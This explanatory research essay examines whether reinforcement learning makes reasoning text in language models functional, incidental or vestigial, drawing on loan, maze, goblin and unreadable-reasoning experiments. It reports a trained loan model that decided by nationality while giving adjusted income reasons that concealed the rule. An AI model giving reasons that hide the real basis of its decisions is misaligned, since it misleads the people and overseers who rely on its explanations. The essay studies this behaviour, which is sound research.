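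Training works like a randomised trial on each word. Given the preceding text, the model picks its next word partly at random, so only the word's own effect can explain a link between that choice and the reward. If "clearly" is followed by better results than the alternatives in the same position, it must be affecting what comes next. Biddulph's claim is therefore too strong as a description of the average update. If text that has no effect does become more common, the cause must be something else, such as chance, shared weights or an effect the text used to have.

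Chance affects what a model learns because each update uses few responses. Suppose four of a group's eight responses are correct, and four contain some irrelevant phrase. The phrase will be split evenly between right and wrong responses only 51% of the time. In the other 49% of groups, the update will make the phrase more or less likely by chance. These changes average zero, but the phrase can still become more or less common over many updates. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) analyses when sampled updates can lock a model into an inferior choice, and finds that the standard method keeps the best option available. This doesn't protect against useless text, because a phrase with no effect on the reward is not an inferior choice.

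Some gains may not depend on an informative reward. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One possible explanation is that clipping, a rule that limits how much a word's probability can change in one update, amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. But the model could also reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from their first 60%, so it may have seen them before. Other models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's improvement largely vanished on a newer test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews the same conflicting findings and treats whether clipping provides a useful learning signal as an open question.

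A behaviour can spread because a model's responses share weights, so a change that makes one response more likely also affects others. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) demonstrated this with pairs of training runs. In each run, a small model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model scored them. The judge preferred one animal, such as elephants, in one run and a different animal in the other. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts. The rules kept the animals' names out of the lists.

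The model's own preference moved towards its judge's animal, relative to the other run, in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment at a 5% false-discovery rate. Judges tended to favour invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and making those words more likely could also change how the model answered questions about animals. The effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the two judges' rewards. The effect was small, and often didn't detectably change which animal the model named. A single run would not have revealed it, because the changes common to both runs varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect.

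Finally, text may have helped when training reinforced it and become useless since. One of Biddulph's examples fits this explanation better than it fits his general claim. Suppose a model earns a reward for approving loans only when the applicant spends more than they earn. At first, a model that discusses income will probably argue for the sensible rule and get the answer wrong. It will do better if it dismisses the surplus as small or talks about the applicant's degree instead. These chains of thought help early in training, although Biddulph says they "do not help the model", because they steer it away from an argument that leads to the wrong answer. Once the model can apply the strange rule directly, they stop helping and training no longer reinforces them.

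### The loan experiment

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues created a task where they knew exactly what determined the reward. They generated descriptions of applicants for a $5,000 loan, including age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. In the main version, the right answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The applicants' finances were unrelated to their nationality.

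They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using eight responses per application. A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points, a valid one up to 0.5, and following the required format for the reasoning and recommendation up to another 0.5. Biddulph remarks that the task is so simple that if the model had learned to write only what it needed to, it should eventually have written nothing. But the format called for a reasoning section, so omitting it could have lowered the reward even if the recommendation was correct. That may explain why the model kept the section, but not why it wrote what it did there.

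The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. GPT-4o-mini classified each response by whether it mentioned nationality and whether it used nationality as a reason. Responses mentioned nationality 42.8% of the time before training and 43.9% afterwards, mostly in summaries of the application. The trained model never gave nationality as a reason, but it adjusted its other reasons to fit. When an applicant's expenses exceeded their income by $1,090, the model called this a minor concern if he was Canadian and a high risk if he was American.

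Arditi and colleagues then tried rules based on other attributes, such as gender, education and whether income exceeded expenses. For each rule, they measured whether the untrained model was more likely to be right when it gave the deciding attribute as a reason. Training tended to make the model give that reason more often if it was, and less often if it was less likely to be right. This finding doesn't cover attributes the model merely mentioned. Under one gender rule, mentions of gender rose from about 75% to 98%, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model gave gender as a reason for its decisions.

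The formula for the expected push predicts this pattern. The quantity p(1−p)(R₁−R₀) is also the covariance between the behaviour and the reward, a measure of how much they vary together, so the initial correlation should have the same sign as the initial push. The formula may also explain why the changes were small. The model never gave nationality as a reason, so p was close to zero and there was almost nothing to reinforce. For the other attributes, giving the reason would have stopped affecting the reward once the model could apply the rule without it.

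The evidence for the pattern is still limited. The researchers call the work preliminary and used only one model. They calculated one correlation for each rule, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same application. The judge also had trouble deciding what counted as a reason. When the rule was to approve people whose expenses exceeded their income, the model called surpluses too small to rely on and deficits too small to worry about. The judge counted both as using income, although neither response revealed the rule.

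### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) applies most of these methods to a model in public use. After launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI noticed that many of the mentions of goblins were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

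The instructions partly explained this, since playful writing is more likely to include a goblin. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words. Responses with goblins or gremlins received higher average scores from the Nerdy personality reward in 76.2% of the datasets. This directly estimates whether R₁ was greater than R₀, but not by how much. Responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with another word and rescoring the response would show whether the word itself earned the extra reward.

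The personality reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins also increased in responses without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. For a rare word, equal proportional increases mean nearly equal changes in the logit, which we would expect if training had strengthened a single tendency shared by both kinds of response. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably spread from the Nerdy training. A stronger test would be to train a second model without the personality reward, as Kim and Choi did with their paired judges, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

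OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. The drop shows only that ChatGPT had stopped giving Nerdy responses, and the model may still have had the habit. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Its fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a model mentions goblins because they earn reward, some of its responses become fine-tuning data, and the next round of training strengthens the habit.

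No single verdict fits the goblins in every condition. The history supports these provisional ones:

| Condition | Objective | Status of the goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with the Nerdy instructions | The personality reward | Functional, if the words themselves raised the score |
| Reinforcement learning without those instructions | The other rewards | Incidental, if the habit spread from the Nerdy training |
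| Fine-tuning GPT-5.5 on examples that contain goblins | Imitating the examples | Functional, because the model has to predict the words |
| GPT-5.5 answering users | Giving a good answer | Probably incidental, though some users may enjoy them |

If OpenAI had continued training a model with the Nerdy instructions but without the reward for creatures, any remaining mentions of goblins would have been vestigial with respect to the personality reward. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of the fine-tuning data and the rewards, so we can't tell how much each contributed. As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 not to talk about goblins in Codex, its coding tool. That instruction suppresses the words but doesn't change the weights that make them likely.

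### Why a reward history does not show present use

A model can start using text that was irrelevant when training first reinforced it. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 of the trained loan model's responses that didn't mention nationality. They changed the applicant's nationality, left the written reasoning as it was, and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so by the end of training the model was mostly basing its recommendations on its own written reasoning and not on the nationality in the application. The remarks about income were incidental at the start, but they might therefore have become useful for carrying the decision to the end of the response.

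A commenter on the experiment interpreted it less generously. The model may decide based on nationality, write an excuse, and then follow the excuse because that is easier than going back to one word in the application. With more training, or with noise in the reasoning, it might learn to ignore the excuse. The model did worse without its reasoning in the forced-answer test, but that doesn't settle the question because the model had no chance to adapt. The reward records can't settle it either, since they contain only the scores and not how the model reached its recommendation.

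A behaviour can still be useful after training has stopped reinforcing it. Mishra and colleagues point out that a prompt contributes nothing to a GRPO update when all the responses to it get the same score. This is true whether the model needed its written working to reach the right answer or could have answered immediately.

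## Removing the behaviour and measuring what is lost

The records of a training run can't show whether a model still needs its written working, so the next test is to take the working away. Let S be the model's score on a stated set of inputs, such as the percentage of questions it answers correctly. The immediate contribution of a behaviour is the score with it minus the score without it:

$$C_0 = S(M, \text{with}) - S(M, \text{without})$$

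M is the finished model. If M scores 90% with its working and 70% without, the immediate contribution is 20 points. Some of those points may be a removal artefact, a loss that arises only because the model is in an unfamiliar situation. To estimate the artefact, we can let the model adapt and then measure again:

$$C_k = S(M_k^{\text{with}}, \text{with}) - S(M_k^{\text{without}}, \text{without})$$

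Two copies of M each receive k further training updates, one with the behaviour and the other without it. Both get the same amount of extra training, so its general effects should largely cancel out. If the copies then score 90% and 88% respectively, the adapted contribution is 2 points and the removal artefact, C₀ − C_k, is about 18. This assumes that the second copy has only adjusted to the removal. If it has learned a new way to do the job, the calculation will overstate the artefact.

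### The forced-answer loan test

Andy Arditi's test of the loan model measured only C₀. He started the model's response with the marker that opens the recommendation, so the model could not write any reasoning first. The modified instructions in the table specified only a recommendation.

| Condition | Agreement with the hidden rule | Points above chance | Share of above-chance performance left |
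|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reasoning | 99.5% | 49.5 | 100% |
| Immediate answer, original instructions | 73.6% | 23.6 | 48% |
| Immediate answer, modified instructions | 81.3% | 31.3 | 63% |

Chance agreement with the rule is 50% because Arditi and colleagues made each applicant American or Canadian with equal probability. A model that didn't use nationality would agree with the rule about half the time, whatever other information it used.

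The model's errors rose from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 4 with the original instructions, and to nearly 1 in 5 with the modified ones. Biddulph attributed this "small reduction in accuracy" to the unfamiliar situation and concluded that the reasoning was "in fact vestigial", but the reduction is not small.

Part of the loss looks like an artefact. The original instructions asked for an analysis that the forced opening prevented, and dropping that request recovered 7.7 points without any training. The modified instructions were also new to the model, so they may have caused some errors too. The test doesn't measure how much of the remaining 18.2-point loss would disappear if the model had time to adapt.

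Separate results for Americans and Canadians would help. A model that rejected every American but approved only 47% of Canadians would score 73.6%. Its recommendations would still depend on nationality, but it would reject too often, which a little retraining could probably correct. A bias towards rejection would be a less plausible explanation if the errors were spread evenly over both groups.

The test also lacks an important control, in which the same model answers immediately but has not yet had reinforcement learning. Biddulph claims that training taught the model to apply the rule without writing anything. If the untrained model scored 50%, training would account for all of the 31.3 points above chance, but if it scored 60%, perhaps because it already favoured Canadians, training would account for fewer. This control would not show how much the format itself reduces accuracy, since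 the untrained model probably wouldn't follow the nationality rule in any format. Measuring that would require a task that the untrained model already does well, such as approving people whose income exceeds their expenses.

A test by Arditi and colleagues also suggests that the reasoning has an effect. When they changed an applicant's nationality but kept the reasoning, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. When Arditi later let the model add to the reasoning first, 75% did. The reasoning therefore influences the recommendation when it is present, but this doesn't prove that the model needs it. A model that can make good recommendations without reasoning might still follow flawed reasoning when given it.

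A commenter on the experiment suggested finding out by starting two responses to applications that differ only in nationality, swapping their reasoning partway through, and rewarding the recommendation that fits the application. Training would then reward the model for ignoring the swapped reasoning whenever it conflicted with the applicant's nationality. Arditi agreed that this could teach the model to ignore its reasoning, but said the aim had been to study what the model learns without such pressure.

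The evidence doesn't justify the word "vestigial", because the immediate contribution was large and Arditi did not measure the adapted contribution. Even if the remarks about income turned out to be idle, they would be incidental rather than vestigial.

### Removal with retraining

Measuring the adapted contribution takes four steps:

1. Collect the finished model's responses to inputs like those in training.
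2. Edit a copy of each response, either deleting the suspect text or replacing it with filler of the same length.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the edited responses and another on the originals, with the same small number of updates.
4. Test both copies on new inputs, each in the format it has just practised.

Deleting a model's chain of thought removes the extra forward passes that come with it, while replacing it with filler keeps them. Comparing the two shows whether the extra passes are all the model needs. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought.

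Retraining could easily teach a model to replace the missing text. In the loan model's case, the edited responses would still pair each application with a recommendation that follows the nationality rule, so fine-tuning on them would teach the rule directly, perhaps faster than reinforcement learning did.

One check is to fine-tune the model from before reinforcement learning on the same edited responses. If it also reaches 99%, the retraining is long enough to teach the task from scratch, and we can learn very little from the trained model's recovery. Another option is to retrain the loan model to answer immediately on unrelated questions. This would teach it the format without any loan decisions, so any improvement on loans would have to come from something it had already learned.

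The experiment also needs parts of the text that we already know are useful or useless. The useful part could be the intermediate results of a multiplication that the model can't do in a single pass. To create a useless part, we could train a copy of the model to insert the same irrelevant sentence into every response. Removing that sentence might disrupt the model at first, but its performance should soon recover.

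These controls help us choose how long to retrain the model. Retraining should be long enough for the model to recover from losing the useless sentence, but too short for it to recover from losing the multiplication. We should fix the length before testing the suspect text, because otherwise we could keep training until we got the result we wanted. If no length separates the two controls, we can't use this method to tell whether the suspect text does anything useful for that model.

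In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment, but they trained each model from scratch instead of retraining a finished one. The models were small, with about 380 million weights, and had to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. One group learned from examples that gave only the solution. A second group also saw a trace before each solution, listing the squares that A*, a standard search algorithm, had considered and their costs. A third group saw real traces from other mazes.

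Each model below was trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm. The "Drunkard" mazes are cave-like and unlike anything in the training data.

| Text before the solution in training | Correct on Wilson mazes | Correct on Drunkard mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The traces helped considerably, since the model that never wrote any solved only a tenth of the familiar mazes despite full training. But they didn't have to describe the right maze. In a second set of models, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, those with swapped traces solved 89.1% of familiar mazes, compared with 56.2% for those with correct traces.

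This shows that the content of the traces is replaceable, but a model trained on correct traces may still use what they contain. To test that, we would have to alter that model's traces. The swapped traces also kept the usual format and some general information about mazes, so they weren't equivalent to rows of dots.

Some evidence suggests that the correct-trace models didn't depend on getting every step right. As problems got longer, the share of correct solutions that had a fully valid trace fell from 87.9% at familiar lengths to 51.8% at the longest. Reinforcement learning on the randomly walled mazes raised the correct-trace model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. However, a single illegal step makes a trace invalid on this measure, and a trace with one mistake could still be useful.

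Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces, using 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped a small share of the traces, then rose as they swapped more, eventually matching or beating the model trained only on correct traces. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. Anyone retraining a model on edited responses should therefore edit all of them, because a mixture could lower the score even if the removed text had done nothing.

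### Why a small contribution is hard to rule out

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with its usual reasoning and gets 80% right, then answers another 1,000 without it and gets 79% right. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about −2.5 to 4.5 points. The experiment is therefore too small to tell whether the reasoning is harmful, useless, or responsible for more than four correct answers per 100 questions.

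The number of answers we need in each condition is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a drop from 80% to 79%, the formula gives about 25,600 answers per condition. Halving the difference we want to detect roughly quadruples the number.

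Asking the same questions with and without the reasoning can greatly reduce the number of questions needed, because differences in difficulty between questions no longer add noise. If removing the reasoning turns 3% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 3,900 questions are enough to detect the one-point loss in accuracy. The reduction depends on how often removing the reasoning changes whether an answer is right.

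To show that a behaviour contributes nothing worth keeping, we need an equivalence margin, the largest loss we are willing to ignore. We should choose it before the experiment, based on how much harm the errors would do. With a margin of one percentage point, we could call the behaviour dispensable only if the upper limit of the confidence interval for the loss were below one point. Only the upper limit matters because a large gain from removing the behaviour would also be a reason to remove it. If the true loss is zero and accuracy is 80%, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 19,800 answers per condition to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below the margin.

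Many published experiments are much smaller. Boppana and colleagues evaluated their classifiers on 528 held-out MMLU questions and 157 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the classifier reached 80% confidence cut its text by half and kept 97% of the accuracy. If accuracy were about 80%, the difference between two independent sets of 157 answers would be uncertain by about nine points either way. Using the same questions for both sets reduces the uncertainty, but 157 are still too few to rule out a loss of a point or two.

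The effect of a rare but important behaviour is hard to detect in average accuracy. If a habit of checking corrects one answer in a thousand, detecting its effect would take about 2.5 million answers per condition. It makes more sense to collect the cases in which the check changed the model's answer, including those where it made the answer worse, and remove the check only from those cases.

### Which reasoning steps affect the answer

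A chain of thought can contain both useful and useless steps, so a test of the whole text may hide what the individual steps do. One common approach is to force an answer at successive points, as Yu and colleagues did. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks how the answer changes and how much the model writes after settling on it. However, we can identify the final change of answer only from the complete text, because until then the model might still find a mistake and change its answer again.

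Another approach is to train a classifier, often called a probe, on the model's internal activity. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), probes can predict from the first few words or word parts of the reasoning whether the solution will be correct, even after controlling for difficulty. But the later steps may still be needed to turn a good start into the right answer.

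Boppana and colleagues compared both methods with a reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the text and judged whether the text had indicated an answer yet. They measured how fast each method's accuracy improved as the text went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU, the probe could predict the final answer from the beginning, and the reader gradually caught up. On GPQA-Diamond, both started near chance and improved together, as we would expect if the model was working out the answer in the text.

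The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 also showed a sign of a removal artefact. As their reasoning went on, the probe became better at predicting the final answer, while forced answering improved little. Boppana and colleagues suggest that forced answering may do worse in smaller models because the prompt demanding an answer is unlike anything the model would write itself. A model's failure to answer early may therefore reflect trouble with the interruption.

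The researchers also looked at steps where the model reconsiders or backtracks, which might be mere habit. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, these made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise, so they are more common when the answer is in doubt. It is less clear whether they help to resolve the doubt. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to come after a change in the probe's prediction, while GPT-OSS's tended to come before one, and the pattern depended heavily on how the researchers defined a change.

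#### Letting the model write a different step

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates another weakness of forced answering with a small maths problem. The question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model initially reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19 because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. In its 13th sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually led it to the right answer.

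When the researchers forced an answer straight after the 13th sentence, the model still got it wrong because it hadn't done the conversion yet. Forced answering therefore didn't show that the sentence was decisive. To measure its effect properly, they let the model continue to the end 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, where the model could write a different sentence instead. The model was much more likely to answer correctly with the 13th sentence in place.

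Their measure of a sentence's importance is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\big]$$

S_i is the original sentence and T_i is the model's replacement for it. The formula compares the final answers that follow each, using only replacements that differ in meaning from the original. D_KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical.

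Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard maths problems. Under forced answering, calculations had the largest effect. Under resampling, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. These results are compatible because a calculation changes what the model can answer immediately, but once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually do the same calculation again.

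Resampling also largely avoids the removal artefact, because the model writes the replacement itself and never has to continue from unnatural text. The researchers also tried blocking the model's access to individual sentences in the existing text, which they acknowledge put the model in an unfamiliar situation. The effects of blocking correlated only weakly with those of resampling (0.20 on average), though the two methods measure partly different things.

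The drawback of resampling is that a step can be necessary and still score close to zero. If the model nearly always produces the same step, or makes up for its absence later, the final answers won't change much. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, make the same point about their own measure. They define the potential of a partial chain of thought as the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from there:

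$$\text{pot}(c_{<t}; x) = P(y = y^* \mid c_{<t}, x)$$

Here x is the question, c_{<t} is the text so far, y is the model's final answer and y* is the correct one. A step that raises the potential gets the model past something difficult. A necessary step, such as a long multiplication, might leave the potential unchanged because the model can do it reliably.

The researchers estimated the potential at each point from 128 continuations, using problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Near a potential of 50%, such an estimate is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the method can find large jumps but not small contributions. Between 36% and 62% of correct responses from six models contained a sharp rise that the researchers call an insight. An example of this kind of step is seeing that n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)+1 equals (n²+3n+1)², which makes an intimidating problem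 easy. Only 15% to 45% of the responses improved steadily throughout.

Between 5% and 41% of the correct responses contained a step that sharply lowered the potential, often because the model had tried a promising method that led nowhere. In up to 20% of the correct responses, depending on the model, the potential stayed near zero until the very end. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote a long argument that never raised the potential, then gave the correct answer, 80, while stating that it didn't follow from the argument. Guessing like this is easier because AIME answers are always whole numbers.

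Bachmann and colleagues also gave Qwen3-0.6B the beginning of a stronger model's chain of thought. With as little as 20% of it, the weaker model solved problems it had previously failed. The content seems to matter here, unlike in the maze experiment, perhaps because competition problems depend more on particular intermediate results. Giving the weaker model the same amount of text from an unrelated problem would show how much of the improvement comes from the content.

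#### Deleting steps from a finished text

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each reasoning step by its causal effect on the model's final prediction, in eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion weights. On maths problems from the MATH dataset, over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps scored 0.005 or less, and the researchers call such steps "decorative". Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved performance.

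Removing many steps together is a better test than removing them one at a time. If a model checks a result twice, deleting either check alone makes no difference, so both look useless, but deleting both might let an error through. The experiment makes it less likely that the steps scored low only because they duplicated each other, although "largely" could include a loss greater than a strict equivalence margin would allow.

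Another problem with deleting steps from finished text is that the model had already read those steps when it wrote the later ones. Suppose a model considers a method, rejects it and then finds a better one. We could cut the rejected method from the text without changing the answer, even if the model would never have found the better method without trying the first. Deletion measures whether the model needs to reread a step. Someone who wants to shorten the model's future responses needs to know whether writing the step changed what came next, which can be measured by resampling from before the step.

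These experiments also use models whose reasoning outsiders can read. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers it interviewed all accepted that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, might not apply to the newest commercial ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed some earlier criticisms as the result of a training quirk in obsolete models. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so outside researchers can't delete or resample individual steps to check whether the findings apply to these models.

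## A disputed case: unreadable text in reasoning traces

Open models show their full chain of thought, so outside researchers can remove parts of it and measure the effect. Arun Jose did this with text that looked like nonsense. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, he describes DeepSeek-R1 starting to answer a chemistry question in clear English and ending up writing "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" between fragments of chemistry. Jose concluded that models get some use from such text, because another open model, QwQ, did much worse when he cut it off. Other researchers have since questioned how he cut the text, the scoring, and whether training produced the nonsense.

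### What the nonsense might be doing

1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, suggests six possible causes of strange text. Jose adds his "vestigially useful" text, listed below as a trigger. Four of these explanations lead to different predictions about removal:

| Explanation | What the words do | Expected effect of removing them |
|---|---|---|
| A new language | The model reasons in them more efficiently than in English | A large loss |
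| A by-product | Nothing; training reinforced them because they accompanied good reasoning | Little or no loss |
| A break from the problem | They separate the model from its earlier text, so it stops repeating itself | A loss, unless other filler takes their place |
| A trigger | They set off useful processing without containing any reasoning | A loss, which filler might or might not prevent |

The first two predictions are 1a3orn's, and the other two follow from the explanations.

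Meaningless text could plausibly help a model, since strings of dots can sometimes replace a readable chain of thought. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 leading models on three artificial reasoning tasks and found that irrelevant filler improved accuracy by up to 13 percentage points.

But a model can also learn to write certain meaningless words more than others without benefiting from them. When Baherwani and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, it became much more likely to write some kinds of filler than others. The filler did not improve its accuracy at test time.

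### Cutting the text where it becomes unreadable

Jose gave 14 models questions from GPQA-Diamond, without the multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. He divided their chains of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score how hard each chunk was to read. A score of 3 might mean some condensed phrasing, and a score of 8 meant mostly unrelated words. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote unreadable text. It usually appeared late in the reasoning, and the model then returned to normal English for its final answer.

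Jose ran the removal test only on QwQ. He cut each chain of thought at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, gave the model everything before the cut, and made it answer immediately. He had also tried letting the model continue reasoning from the cut, but it very often wrote at least as much again.

His post reports "a 36% increase in incorrect answers", while the paper's abstract reports that accuracy fell by 53%. The two figures could describe the same change. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and let c be the original share of right answers. A 53% fall leaves 0.47c, so

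$$1 - 0.47c = 1.36(1 - c), \quad \text{which gives} \quad c \approx 0.40$$

Right answers would then have fallen from about 40% to 19%, and wrong answers would have risen from about 60% to 81%. If Jose meant that wrong answers rose by 36 percentage points, the original accuracy would have been about 68%. The 40% figure is more plausible, since DeepSeek-R1 got only 37% of these questions right in Jose's data. The calculation is approximate because his grading code also allowed partially correct answers.

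Jose also collected 100 responses from QwQ to each question and checked whether the more readable ones were more often right. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, with an average of 0.061. He took this as evidence against the idea that the unreadable text is a more efficient private language, since the less readable responses should then have been right more often.

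The average correlation is small, but it doesn't rule out a useful difference. If half the responses were unreadable and 40% were right, a correlation of 0.061 would mean a gap in accuracy of about six percentage points. We also can't conclude much from the mix of positive and negative results, because with 100 responses chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.2 in either direction.

Even a correlation of zero would not show that the unreadable text was useless. Jose found more of it on harder questions, and QwQ may also write more of it when an attempt at a given question is going badly. If the text then helps some of those attempts succeed, its benefit could offset the bad start and leave no correlation.

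### Whether the cut removed more than nonsense

A commenter on Jose's post pointed out that a chain of thought may become readable again after a patch of nonsense. Cutting at the first unreadable chunk also removes any useful reasoning after it, so accuracy could fall even if the nonsense did nothing. The chemistry example shows how this might happen, because DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer in the middle of its least readable passage.

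Jose repeated the test with 500-character chunks and got similar results. This addresses the worry that a large chunk might contain much readable text along with the nonsense, but not the commenter's objection, since the cut still discards everything after it.

A useful control would be to cut readable responses to the same questions at similar points and demand an answer. If they lost as much accuracy as the unreadable ones, the loss would come from stopping early. Jose does not report this comparison.

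The commenter suggested having a capable model delete only the nonsensical words, and guessed that accuracy would not fall much. Jose doubted that a model could tell which words to delete. He had shown Claude a strange passage from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and Claude reported being confused. Some odd words have a meaning, but a reader may need to see many other transcripts to work it out.

Even perfect deletion could cause a removal artefact, so another commenter proposed removal with retraining. The commenter was 90% confident that accuracy would fall by no more than 3% for any of the models Jose had studied, and thought that more careful deletion could bring the loss below 1%. Biddulph suggested a similar experiment in which dots might replace the nonsense.

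Jose had wanted to try something similar but never got round to it. He predicted a loss of more than 3%, but less than his cut had produced. But his prediction was about models whose reasoning is at least as unreadable as o3's. He said DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ are fairly readable about half the time, so both predictions could be right.

Nobody seems to have published the experiment. In the closest work, *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) removed up to 30% of the words and word parts from ordinary chains of thought and graded what was left. Most of the damage was minor, such as missing punctuation, and the paper concludes that the shortened texts are still suitable for training another model. This makes the proposed experiment look practical, but it doesn't show whether nonsense contributes.

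### A different host, and much less nonsense

Jose sent his questions to DeepSeek-R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host open models. Each host chooses its own software and settings, and mistakes in these can make a model write what the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist calls "token soup". Based on experience with DeepSeek-R1, nostalgebraist suspected that such mistakes had produced Jose's examples.

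In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again with a different host. Both experiments used the first 100 questions of GPQA-Diamond, with three responses to each and GPT-4o as the grader. The results were very different:

| | Jose's host (Targon) | New host (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average unreadability score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
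| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The rise in correct answers could be due to chance, because the difference is uncertain by roughly eight points either way with about 300 responses from each host. The fall in incorrect answers is more convincing.

The difference was largest where the original text was least readable. On questions whose three original responses had an average score of 7 or more, 78% of the answers from Jose's host were wrong, compared with 48% from the new host. These questions do seem harder, since the new host's overall error rate was only 28.8%, but difficulty can't explain the gap between the two hosts on the same questions.

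Jose had tried to avoid this problem by filtering out hosts labelled as storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. He remembered that those hosts were the ones that returned readable text. But according to nostalgebraist, Targon and Novita both seem to have used the same 8-bit format, so the label didn't identify the faulty setup. Jose later said he should have tested each host's accuracy to find out which was running the model properly.

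He found the re-run "pretty convincing" and accepted that bad hosting had contaminated his results, leaving some of the paper's claims without good evidence. But he didn't think it showed that the nonsense was useless. Unreadable reasoning might help a model more than no reasoning at that point, even if readable reasoning would help it more still. nostalgebraist agreed with the distinction, said that the re-run had compared the nonsense only with readable reasoning, and called the idea that it was also no better than stopping early "just a hunch".

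The re-run also matters because it bears on whether the nonsense was learned at all. "Functional", "vestigial" and "incidental" all describe behaviours that training produced. If a host's settings caused most of DeepSeek-R1's nonsense, it wasn't a learned behaviour, and the training history wouldn't explain its origin. The model may still have learned how to carry on after nonsense, which is a different behaviour.

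It also weakens Jose's argument that reinforcement learning was responsible. He noted that DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek made R1 from, almost never writes unreadable text. That comparison is informative only if the hosts ran both models correctly.

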